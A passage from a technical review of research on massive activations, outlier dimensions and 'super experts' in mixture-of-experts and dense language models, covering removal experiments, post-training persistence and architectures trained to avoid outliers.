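2. An extreme weight in that expert's down-projection produces a huge value in one dimension, which the layer adds to the residual stream.
3. Expert 92 in layer 2 and expert 82 in layer 3 do the same, making the value larger.
4. The value stays in the stream through nearly all the later layers, where the first token acts as an attention sink.

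The extreme weights of all three experts write to dimension 940 of the hidden vector. The experts' largest outputs add up to 1,714 before the router's weights reduce them, which is consistent with the peak of 1,512 that Chen and his co-authors measured. When Su and his co-authors switched off all three experts, the massive activations disappeared.

### The same experts after post-training

The team then looked for super experts in different releases of the same models.

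| Model | Releases compared | Super experts in every release |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | Base and three post-trained versions | Layer 1 expert 68, layer 2 expert 92, layer 3 expert 82 |
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite | Base and Chat | Layer 3 expert 54, layer 4 expert 38 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | Base and Instruct | Layer 1 expert 3 |

The lists are identical in every comparison with a base model, with recall and Jaccard overlap both equal to 1. They also stayed the same across English, Chinese, mathematics and code, so this measurement avoids the prompt-to-prompt noise that affected lists of attention-key channels.

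Two of the three post-trained Qwen3 versions, Instruct-2507 and Thinking-2507, are later releases. Qwen trained Thinking-2507 to reason at length before answering. An appendix presents the four releases as different training stages, but all four are finished models. Comparing them therefore shows that the experts survived several kinds of post-training, but not when the experts first became extreme during pre-training.

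Strictly speaking, a set of experts has been shown to persist, not a dimension. Su and his co-authors report which dimension the experts write to, 940, for only one version of Qwen3-30B-A3B. In another version, the same expert could write to a different dimension only if a different weight in its down-projection had become extreme, so dimension 940 very likely persisted too.

The sizes changed somewhat. *Not All Drift Is a Mechanism* (Aleksandrov, Bashirov and colleagues, 2026) measured the three experts in two post-trained versions of Qwen3-30B-A3B on the same text.

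| Expert | Original post-trained version | Instruct-2507 | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 1 expert 68 | 456 | 468 | +3% |
| Layer 2 expert 92 | 732 | 840 | +15% |
| Layer 3 expert 82 | 428 | 466 | +9% |

In DeepSeek-V2-Lite, the largest output of expert 54 is nearly the same in the base and Chat models. Su and his co-authors measured 1,424 in the Chat model, and *What We Keep of What We Forget* (Ali, Bibi and colleagues, 2026) reports 1,432 in the base model, measured on different text.

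The post-trained models inherited these experts and their extreme weights, so the match alone doesn't show that they still need them.

### What happens without the super experts

Su and his co-authors tested whether the models need their super experts by skipping those experts whenever the router selected them. For comparison, they also removed the same number of randomly chosen experts. The first three rows give averages over nine standard tests of knowledge and reasoning, and the last two give averages over five harder tests of science, mathematics and programming.

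| Model | Full model | Super experts removed | Random experts removed | Perplexity, full → super experts removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B-A3B, answering directly | 70.22 | 55.00 | 70.36 | 8.70 → 59.86 |
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite, base | 60.27 | 43.90 | 60.30 | 6.31 → 10.75 |
| Mixtral 8x7B, base | 67.84 | 49.38 | 67.82 | 3.84 → 6.23 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B, reasoning first | 69.37 | 4.02 | 69.33 | 8.70 → 59.86 |
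| DeepSeek-R1 | 75.64 | 1.81 | 75.53 | 3.33 → 5.18 |

The two reasoning models may collapse because their answers are long, not because training for reasoning made them more dependent on super experts. DeepSeek-R1's perplexity rises by about 56%, less than in DeepSeek-V2-Lite, yet its score drops almost to zero. Without their super experts, both reasoning models tend to repeat a phrase until they reach the length limit, and longer answers give them more chances to get stuck. If a model had a 1 in 1,000 chance of getting stuck at each token, it would finish 95% of 50-token answers but fewer than 1% of 5,000-token ones.

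Qwen3's scores when it answers directly fit this explanation. Removing its super experts lowers its score only from 79.50 to 76.05 on ARC-Easy, a multiple-choice science test, but from 89.61 to 42.38 on GSM8K, where it has to write out solutions to school mathematics problems.

Random experts are also a weak comparison because their outputs are usually small. Su and his co-authors ran a somewhat better test on three experts with extreme outputs in Qwen3's last layer. Removing them raised perplexity only from 8.70 to 8.71. However, no later layer processes their output, so even a large change to it may have little effect.

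Aleksandrov and colleagues used a more closely matched control, removing only the channel that carries expert 68's extreme value, and only at the first three tokens. From layer 3 onwards, the attention sink lost two-thirds of its share of attention. A random change of the same overall size moved much less attention. This links the sink to the massive activation rather than to the rest of the expert's output, although they did not measure the effect on accuracy.

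Ali and his co-authors confirmed that DeepSeek-V2-Lite depends on its super experts. On a set of nine tests, the model scored 57.97 without the two super experts and 66.83 without two other experts from the same layers. Removing expert 54 alone lowered the score by 5.17 points but raised perplexity only from 9.45 to 9.76, so perplexity can fail to reflect much of the damage. The 8.86-point loss from removing both super experts is smaller than the 16.4 points that Su and his co-authors found, but the two groups used different tests, and Ali's group let the router choose replacements for the missing experts.

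These results don't show whether post-training changed how much the models depend on super experts, because neither team removed the experts from both the base and post-trained versions of the same model. They tested DeepSeek-V2-Lite and Mixtral as base models, and Su and his co-authors tested Qwen3-30B-A3B after post-training.

### Why continued dependence is stronger evidence

Qwen3-30B-A3B has the same super experts as its base model and still fails badly without them. Removing them would do little harm if the post-trained model no longer used the outliers it inherited, so it must still be using what they produce. Persistence and dependence together support the general-mechanism reading better than persistence alone.

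Released base models and their post-trained versions don't support the view that outlier dimensions hold task knowledge. In these models, a token's hidden vector depends only on that token and the ones before it, so a massive activation at the first token can't contain information about a question that comes later. When Aleksandrov and his co-authors put text into Qwen3's chat format, the super experts' outputs peaked at the second token, which marks the speaker's role, in all 232 inputs they checked. The value there can't depend on whether the film review that follows is positive or negative.

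The post-trained models may have inherited this dependence from pre-training, when the later layers learned to work with an attention sink. The removal tests therefore don't show that post-training would rebuild the super experts if the base model lacked them.

GPT-OSS-20B shows that a model can have huge outliers without depending on them much. Aleksandrov and his co-authors found that expert 5 in layer 6 and expert 5 in layer 17 reach outputs of 43,008 and 54,272. They tested the model on a task that involved labelling abusive online comments, scored from 0 to 1. Without these two experts, its score was 0.660, compared with 0.631 for the full model. The built-in substitute for attention sinks in GPT-OSS, which lets each head attend to no token, may make the massive activations less necessary. (Qiu and colleagues reported that GPT-OSS has no massive activations, but Chen and his co-authors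 also measured a peak of 43,008 in this version.)

Qwen3 and GPT-OSS both have outliers, but removing them affects the two models differently, at least on this task. Checking only whether outliers are present would miss this difference.

Some mixture-of-experts models don't seem to have super experts. Ali and his co-authors found none in Moonlight, where activations grow smoothly from layer to layer. In OLMoE, values in the residual stream are about 100 times smaller than in DeepSeek-V2-Lite, too small for the original test to detect. A version of the test adjusted for scale flagged expert 9 in layer 1, but removing it lowered performance by only 0.17 points, which is within the range of chance. These findings contradict the claim by Su and his co-authors that super experts are an intrinsic property of mixture-of-experts models. Like the low peaks of Qwen3.5, they also suggest that a capable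 language model doesn't need such extreme activations.

### A prefix that silenced the super experts

Aleksandrov and his co-authors also found an apparent case of non-persistence in Qwen3-30B-A3B-Instruct-2507. They adapted the model to the comment-labelling task by prefix tuning, which freezes all the weights and trains extra keys and values in every layer. These act like learned tokens placed before the text, and the attention heads can use them along with the real text.

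With one 500-token prefix, the largest output of each super expert on this task fell below 1. Removing the experts then lowered the model's score only from 0.807 to 0.803, so the model no longer depended much on them. This result varied with the details of training.

| Prefix | Largest outputs of experts 68, 92 and 82 | Score | Score without super experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 422, 800, 458 | 0.461 | 0.328 |
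| Learning rate 0.00003 | 0.55, 16.1, 520 | 0.807 | 0.328 |
| Learning rate 0.0001 | all below 1 | 0.807 | 0.803 |
| Learning rate 0.0001, second seed | 440, 756, 456 | – | – |
| Learning rate 0.0001, third seed | 185, 680, 452 | – | – |

A model that never assigned a label would score 0.328. So although two prefixes both scored 0.807, one left the model completely dependent on a super expert and the other left it almost independent of all three. At the higher learning rate, all three experts stayed active in two of the three seeds.

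The extreme weights never changed, so fine-tuning did not erase the outliers, and removing the prefix restores the original model exactly. The extreme activations did disappear while the prefix was in use, so the outliers would appear lost in a test of activations alone, even though all of them remain in the weights.

The task may have been possible without super experts only because it was so narrow. With this prefix, the model's perplexity on Wikipedia text rose from 6.97 to 275. The missing super experts may not be the only reason, as even an untrained prefix raised perplexity to 48. When the team removed the trained prefix from the first six layers, which include the three with super experts, perplexity fell to about 9 and the task score was still about 0.76. They don't report whether the super experts became active again.

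The experiment also suggests that extreme activations may not survive LoRA fine-tuning, even though LoRA usually freezes the weights that produce them. The output of those weights depends on their input, and a prefix that changed only what attention could draw on was enough to stop all three experts from producing extreme activations. Researchers therefore have to measure the activations after training to know whether they survived.

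## Models trained to have smaller outliers or none

Qwen3-30B-A3B fails without its super experts, but this shows only that the finished model depends on them. If outliers serve a necessary function, a model trained without them should either perform worse or fulfill that function some other way. Several teams have tested this by changing the architecture before pre-training. In most of their experiments, models with far smaller outliers performed about as well as ordinary ones, often with a new component that seems to serve the same function as the outliers.

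### Near-constant values that act as biases

The view that massive activations act as biases rests on experiments by Sun, Chen and colleagues, who changed these activations at the layer where they first appear. In LLaMA2-7B, this meant changing at most four values per text, the largest of which has a standard deviation of only 5.5% of its average. When they set these values to zero, perplexity became too large to compute and average accuracy on five tests fell from 68.95% to 36.75%. When they instead replaced them with their averages from other texts, accuracy was 68.94%. Zeroing the same number of ordinary values did no damage.

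A year later, *A Refined Analysis of Massive Activations in LLMs* (Owen, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2025) repeated the test on many more models. The table shows perplexity on Wikipedia text for seven of them.

| Model | Unchanged | Set to zero | Set to average |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA2-7B | 5.13 | 8,977 | 5.13 |
| Mistral 7B | 4.99 | 26 million | 4.99 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 6.88 | 172 | 6.90 |
| Falcon 7B | 10.89 | 110 | 10.89 |
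| Falcon 2 11B | 4.91 | 5.28 | 4.91 |
| Phi-4 14B | 6.08 | 6.23 | 6.08 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 5.49 | 5.52 | 5.49 |

Replacing these values with their average is harmless in all seven models, so the finding that they are nearly constant generalises well. But the finding that models can't do without them does not hold for every model. Setting them to zero makes Gemma 3 4B fail but barely changes the 12-billion-parameter version. Owen and colleagues found no reliable way to predict which models would fail.

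If a model only needs a constant, its designers could provide one. Sun, Chen and colleagues gave every attention head in a small GPT-2 an extra learned key and value (the value is the vector a head passes on from a token it attends to). The head can attend to this pair as if it were another token, and the pair is the same for every text. Trained from scratch, the model performed as well as an ordinary GPT-2 and had no massive activations. Adding a learned token to the start of the input instead did not remove the massive activations, perhaps because that token still has to pass through the early layers before it can serve as a fixed target.

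This remedy doesn't work in every model. Owen and colleagues also found smaller activations in GPT-2, but the model scored lower throughout training on HellaSwag, a test of commonsense reasoning. In a Llama-style model with a billion parameters, the largest activation was 1,512 with the extra pair and 1,416 without it. Attention went to the extra pair in layers 3 to 6 and then returned to the marker at the start of the text.

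### Reducing what attention adds

An and colleagues trained five small GPT-2 models to find out what the extra pair replaces. Let A be a head's ordinary output, v′ a learned vector, p the attention weight that an extra key would receive, and s a learned scaling factor that depends on the context.

| Change to attention | Output | Outliers after training |
|---|---|---|
| None | A | Yes |
| Fixed bias | A + v′ | Yes |
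| Context-dependent bias | A + p·v′ | Yes |
| Extra key and value | (1 − p)·A + p·v′ | No |
| Context-dependent scaling | s·A | No |

The third and fourth versions differ only in the factor (1 − p). If the extra key receives 90% of the attention, this factor reduces the ordinary output to a tenth of its size. The last version has no bias and still prevents outliers. So the extra pair probably worked in GPT-2 because it let heads reduce their output, not because it supplied a constant.

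An attention sink can serve the same purpose in an ordinary model. The value vector at the first token is usually small, so a head that puts 90% of its attention there adds little to the hidden vector. A nearly constant activation can also have an effect that depends on context, because it makes the first token a fixed target while the attention each head puts there varies with context.

Experiments at a larger scale partly support this explanation. Sun, Canziani and colleagues trained 7-billion-parameter models with gates that multiply the attention output. Gates calculated from the current hidden vector nearly eliminated both massive activations and sinks, with little effect on perplexity. But strong sinks remained when the gates depended only on a token's position or identity. A head therefore seems to need a way to reduce its output depending on context.

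However, a model doesn't need an enormous activation to form attention sinks. In the same series of experiments, normalising only the inputs to the queries and keys, together with the output of each block, cut the largest activation from 3,818 to 92. The share of attention heads' positions that acted as sinks fell only from 46.0% to 42.0%, and perplexity went from 10.1 to 10.0. Turning off weight decay raised the largest activation to 12,275 and perplexity to 10.4. Whatever the sinks do for the model, they don't become more useful as the activations grow.

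### Shrinking the other dimensions through normalisation

Qiu and colleagues proposed in January 2026 that dimensions with large values for most tokens have a similar effect through RMSNorm, causing it to shrink the other dimensions while contributing little to its output themselves because their gains are tiny.

For example, suppose the first three dimensions have a gain of 1 and the fourth has a gain of 0.006:

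- (1, −1, 1, 1) has a root mean square of 1 and becomes (1, −1, 1, 0.006).
- (1, −1, 1, 7) has a root mean square of 3.6 and becomes (0.28, −0.28, 0.28, 0.012).

By changing only the fourth value, the model has reduced the rest of the layer's input by 72%. More generally, if the outlier accounts for a share r of the vector's length, its gain is at most ε times the largest gain, and the largest gain is 1, the root mean square of the output can be no more than

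√(1 − r² + ε²r²)

In the second vector, r is about 0.97, so the limit is 0.24. The larger the outlier's share, the smaller the output.

To test whether models need this mechanism, the team trained 2-billion-parameter models on 120 billion tokens each. A lower final loss is better.

| Change | Largest activation | Final loss |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6,000 | 1.964 |
| Values clipped at 1,000 | 1,000 | 1.970 |
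| Values clipped at 100 | – | Training failed |
| Sigmoid in the feed-forward gate | 1,300 | 1.975 |
| Dynamic Tanh instead of RMSNorm | 73 | 2.216 |
| Gated attention | 2,800 | 1.957 |
| Gated attention, values clipped at 10 | 10 | 1.960 |
| Gated attention and PreAffine | 640 | 1.954 |
| Gated attention and GatedNorm | 430 | 1.951 |
| Gated attention, GatedNorm and sigmoid | 280 | 1.948 |

All four changes made without gated attention harmed the models. Clipping limits outliers directly. A sigmoid only produces values between 0 and 1, which makes it harder for the feed-forward layers to create outliers. Dynamic Tanh replaces normalisation with a function that treats each dimension separately, so a large value in one dimension can't shrink the others. Qiu and colleagues conclude that outlier-driven rescaling is essential for stable training and good performance.

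A model with gated attention, clipped so that no value in its residual stream could exceed 10, reached a slightly lower loss than the ordinary model, whose values peaked at 6,000. Clipping raised the gated model's loss by only 0.003. Large values therefore seem to matter much less once attention has another way to reduce its output.

Other teams' results for Dynamic Tanh also conflict with the claim. A loss increase of 0.252 raises perplexity by about 29%. But when Sun, Canziani and colleagues used Dynamic Tanh in a 7-billion-parameter model, perplexity was 10.0, slightly better than the ordinary model's 10.1, and the largest activation fell to 153. In Owen and colleagues' 1-billion-parameter model, accuracy fell only from 50.3% to 49.9%, though they had to choose the size of the initial weights carefully to keep the loss that small.

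The learning rate may explain much of the disagreement. The ordinary model in the first study trained at 0.0043, but the version with Dynamic Tanh failed at 0.001 and succeeded only at 0.0005. The 7-billion-parameter models trained at 0.0003, and both versions were stable. Normalisation, and perhaps the outliers that depend on it, may help models tolerate a high learning rate without being needed for a good final result.

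The evidence that outliers can be replaced is more convincing than the evidence that they are essential. PreAffine multiplies each dimension by a learned number before RMSNorm. In a larger mixture-of-experts model, it multiplied dimension 1326 by 7.19, and the normalisation gain then multiplied it by 0.06. The outlier had mostly moved from the hidden vector into the parameters, so a search of the hidden vectors could miss it.

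GatedNorm instead multiplies each dimension after normalisation by a number between 0 and 1 calculated from the vector itself:

new output = gate(y) × y

Gating lets the model shrink its layer inputs without an outlier. The sigmoid raised the loss by 0.011 without gating but lowered it by 0.003 with both kinds of gating. Apparently, making outliers harder to produce hurts the model only if it has no substitute for them. However, the 0.003 reduction is small enough to be chance, and gates could also help for reasons unrelated to outliers.

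GatedNorm still helped in a 24.6-billion-parameter model trained on 500 billion tokens. Adding it to a model that already had gated attention raised the average score on 11 tests from 52.71 to 54.79. After conversion to 4-bit arithmetic, the average was 50.89 without GatedNorm and 53.43 with it. The model did better with smaller outliers, so it no longer needed the larger ones for whatever benefit they had provided.

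### An outlier that came back

One explanation for outliers is that the residual stream has two jobs. Layers use it as a workspace, and the model also reads its final answer from it. An outlier might be a makeshift way of protecting information from being overwritten. Vemula (2026), in *Massive Activations Are Architecturally Robust*, tested this by giving small models two streams. Layers can write to and erase from the first, D, while the second, C, only accumulates material from D:

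new C = old C + c·P(D)

Here c is a learned gate between 0 and 1, and P is a learned transformation that initially leaves D unchanged. By the end of training, the model predicts words from C alone. C should therefore have no outliers if the double role caused them.

Vemula measured the average absolute value of each dimension and divided the largest by the median, calling the result the fixed-dimension ratio. A second measure, first-token concentration, is the largest dimension's size at the first token divided by its average size over all tokens. These are the results for models with 290 million parameters.

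| Model | Fixed-dimension ratio | First-token concentration | Layers with the same top dimension |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 28.3 | 1.01 | 92% |
| Query-key normalisation | 6.8 | 0.13 | 50% |
| Separate channel C | 7.0 | 3.36 | 58% |
| Separate channel C, fewer additions | 6.3 | 4.69 | 96% |

The separate channel contained an outlier in dimension 22, the same dimension as in the workspace. Its ratio was a quarter of the standard model's, but the outlier was much more concentrated at the first token. When a stronger penalty discouraged additions to C, the same dimension ranked first in nearly every layer. Vemula concludes that the model rebuilds the outlier because it needs one, although the experiment can't show what the outlier is needed for.

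The results support the narrower conclusion that separating the two roles doesn't remove outliers. The model may not have rebuilt them, because C is made of transformed copies of D. An outlier in dimension 22 of D will appear in dimension 22 of C unless training changes P enough to remove it. Closed gates can also explain the penalty's effect on consistency. When the gate is closed, C doesn't change, so its top dimension stays the same from one layer to the next. This doesn't explain why concentration at the first token increased.

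The results for query-key normalisation, which rescales the queries and keys before a head compares them, are harder to reconcile with the functional reading. This method lowered the ratio to 6.8 and nearly eliminated the top dimension's activity at the first token. Yet perplexity stayed between 55.4 and 57.7 across all four models, so if the first-token outlier does something useful, these models can evidently do it another way. However, the top dimension in the standard model was no larger at the first token than elsewhere, so it was not a typical massive activation.

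Vemula trained only one model per setting and doesn't report the effect of removing the outlier in C. The 290-million-parameter models also had worse perplexity than the 160-million-parameter ones (about 56 compared with 41), which suggests that the larger models were undertrained.

### Making variance more or less even during fine-tuning

All these models had their new components from the start of pre-training. A model that already has outliers may find it harder to do without them. Rudman and Eickhoff tested a related question by changing how evenly variance spreads across directions while they fine-tuned BERT, ALBERT and DistilBERT. Their method adds a term to the loss:

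loss = task loss + λ·(1 − evenness)

Evenness is 1 when variance is equal in all directions and 0 when it lies in a single direction. A positive λ pushes the model towards more even variance, and a negative λ towards less. Small batches give unreliable estimates of evenness, so the method combines each batch with statistics from a sample of 250,000 token vectors.

The table compares ordinary fine-tuning with the best results for a negative λ, averaged over five seeds. Most scores are accuracies, but CoLA and STS-B use correlations. SQuAD, a question-answering task, uses F1, which gives credit for partly correct answers.

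| Task | ALBERT | BERT | DistilBERT |
|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 93.08 → 93.08 | 92.40 → 92.65 | 91.36 → 91.42 |
| QNLI | 90.28 → 91.41 | 89.49 → 89.51 | 87.40 → 86.25 |
| RTE | 71.34 → 72.56 | 62.24 → 62.53 | 56.82 → 58.05 |
| MRPC | 86.96 → 87.84 | 86.51 → 86.76 | 83.68 → 84.17 |
| QQP | 89.98 → 89.97 | 90.44 → 90.36 | 89.57 → 89.67 |
| CoLA | 54.56 → 55.22 | 59.22 → 59.60 | 50.16 → 50.03 |
| STS-B | 89.07 → 88.91 | 86.15 → 86.44 | 84.75 → 85.28 |
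| SST-5 | 54.23 → 55.02 | 50.00 → 50.64 | 49.48 → 50.13 |
| SQuAD | 90.32 → 90.33 | 87.02 → 87.76 | 83.23 → 83.69 |

Making the variance less even gave a higher score in 21 of the 27 comparisons, but the average gain was only about a third of a point. The researchers also tuned two settings that ordinary fine-tuning doesn't have, which gave their method more chances to score well. Making the variance more even tended to lower scores, most clearly on RTE, STS-B and SQuAD.

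This doesn't show that the models need their original outlier dimensions. Separating the classes raises variance, so a penalty on uneven variance hinders the task even in a model that had no outliers before fine-tuning. The measure also doesn't depend on the coordinate system, so it gives the same result whether the variance lies in one dimension or in a direction that mixes hundreds of them.

The researchers point out that fine-tuning is short and requires rapid changes, so evenness might be less harmful if training encouraged it from the start. GatedNorm offers some support for this idea, since using it throughout pre-training made activations smoother and improved performance.

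### Masking the first token during fine-tuning

Shi, Wang and colleagues intervened on massive activations more directly in *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (May 2026). They located the layer where these activations emerge, which is layer 7 in Qwen3-4B. In the following layers, they set part of the first token's input to attention to zero, choosing the dimensions with the largest normalisation gains rather than the largest activations.

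The table gives average scores on five tests of knowledge and reasoning. The unmasked fine-tuned model scored 64.43.

| Share of dimensions masked | Masked only after fine-tuning | Masked during fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 64.91 | 64.92 |
| 30% | 64.88 | 64.73 |
| 50% | 64.74 | 64.76 |
| 70% | 64.63 | 64.88 |
| 100% | 37.89 | 62.24 |

The gains are at most half a point and don't appear in every model. In Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, masking after fine-tuning slightly lowered all five scores. Shi and colleagues argue that the first token's vector is too rigid and that masking makes attention more flexible, but gains this small are weak evidence for that. It is more surprising that masking 70% of the vector did little or no harm.

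Control tests show that the choice of dimensions matters. ARC-Challenge tests science with mostly four-option questions, and PIQA tests physical common sense with two-option questions.

| Masking after fine-tuning | PIQA | ARC-Challenge |
|---|---|---|
| None | 80.30 | 86.69 |
| Largest gains | 81.03 | 87.54 |
| Random dimensions | 56.02 | 57.52 |
| Largest activations | 49.24 | 29.10 |

Masking the largest activations reduced the model roughly to guessing. The dimensions with the largest gains must therefore be mostly different from those with the largest activations, which fits Qiu and colleagues' finding that dimensions with large values tend to have very small gains. Random masks probably do so much damage because they sometimes include the massive activations. The method's success is therefore not evidence that Qwen3-4B can do without its massive activations, and the control that masked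 the largest activations indicates that it can't without a chance to adapt.

Fine-tuning recovers most of the performance lost to 100% masking, which stops attention in the later layers from receiving anything from the first token's hidden vector. The average score falls to 37.89 without training, but fine-tuning with the mask in place raises it to 62.24, 2.2 points below normal.

The mathematics of attention suggests how the model could recover. A zero input produces a zero key and a zero value in Qwen3. The first token then adds e⁰ = 1 to the sum that normalises the attention weights but adds nothing to the output:

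output = (sum of eˢ·v over the other tokens) / (1 + sum of eˢ over the other tokens)

Here s is the score that a query gives a token and v is that token's value. If the other tokens' exponentials add up to 0.1, the output is about 9% of what it would have been without the 1. Heads can therefore still reduce their output without a massive activation. But the model first has to learn queries that give the other tokens low scores when a head has little to add, which would explain why it has to be trained with the mask. Nobody has checked whether the fine-tuned model does this.

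Recovery was less complete after other kinds of fine-tuning. With full masking, the score on school mathematics problems was 14.59 instead of 20.26, and the model complied with more harmful requests. Some of this may be because the team trained the model with the mask in many layers but ran these tests with it in only one. The massive activation also remained in the residual stream, where the feed-forward layers could still use it.

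Adding a substitute during fine-tuning can make a model worse. When the same team fine-tuned Qwen3-4B with gated attention added, its average on a similar set of five tests fell from 73.2 to 69.8. Gated attention had improved the models that Qiu and colleagues pre-trained with it, but Qwen3-4B had already learned to work with sinks and massive activations, and fine-tuning gave it only a short time to adjust.

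An outlier dimension can therefore serve a real function and still be replaceable. Attention heads seem to benefit from being able to reduce their output, and a sink, an extra key or a gate can each allow this. But once a dimension takes on this role during pre-training, many later weights depend on it, so fine-tuning usually leaves it in place, even if a different dimension, or none, would have worked as well from the start.
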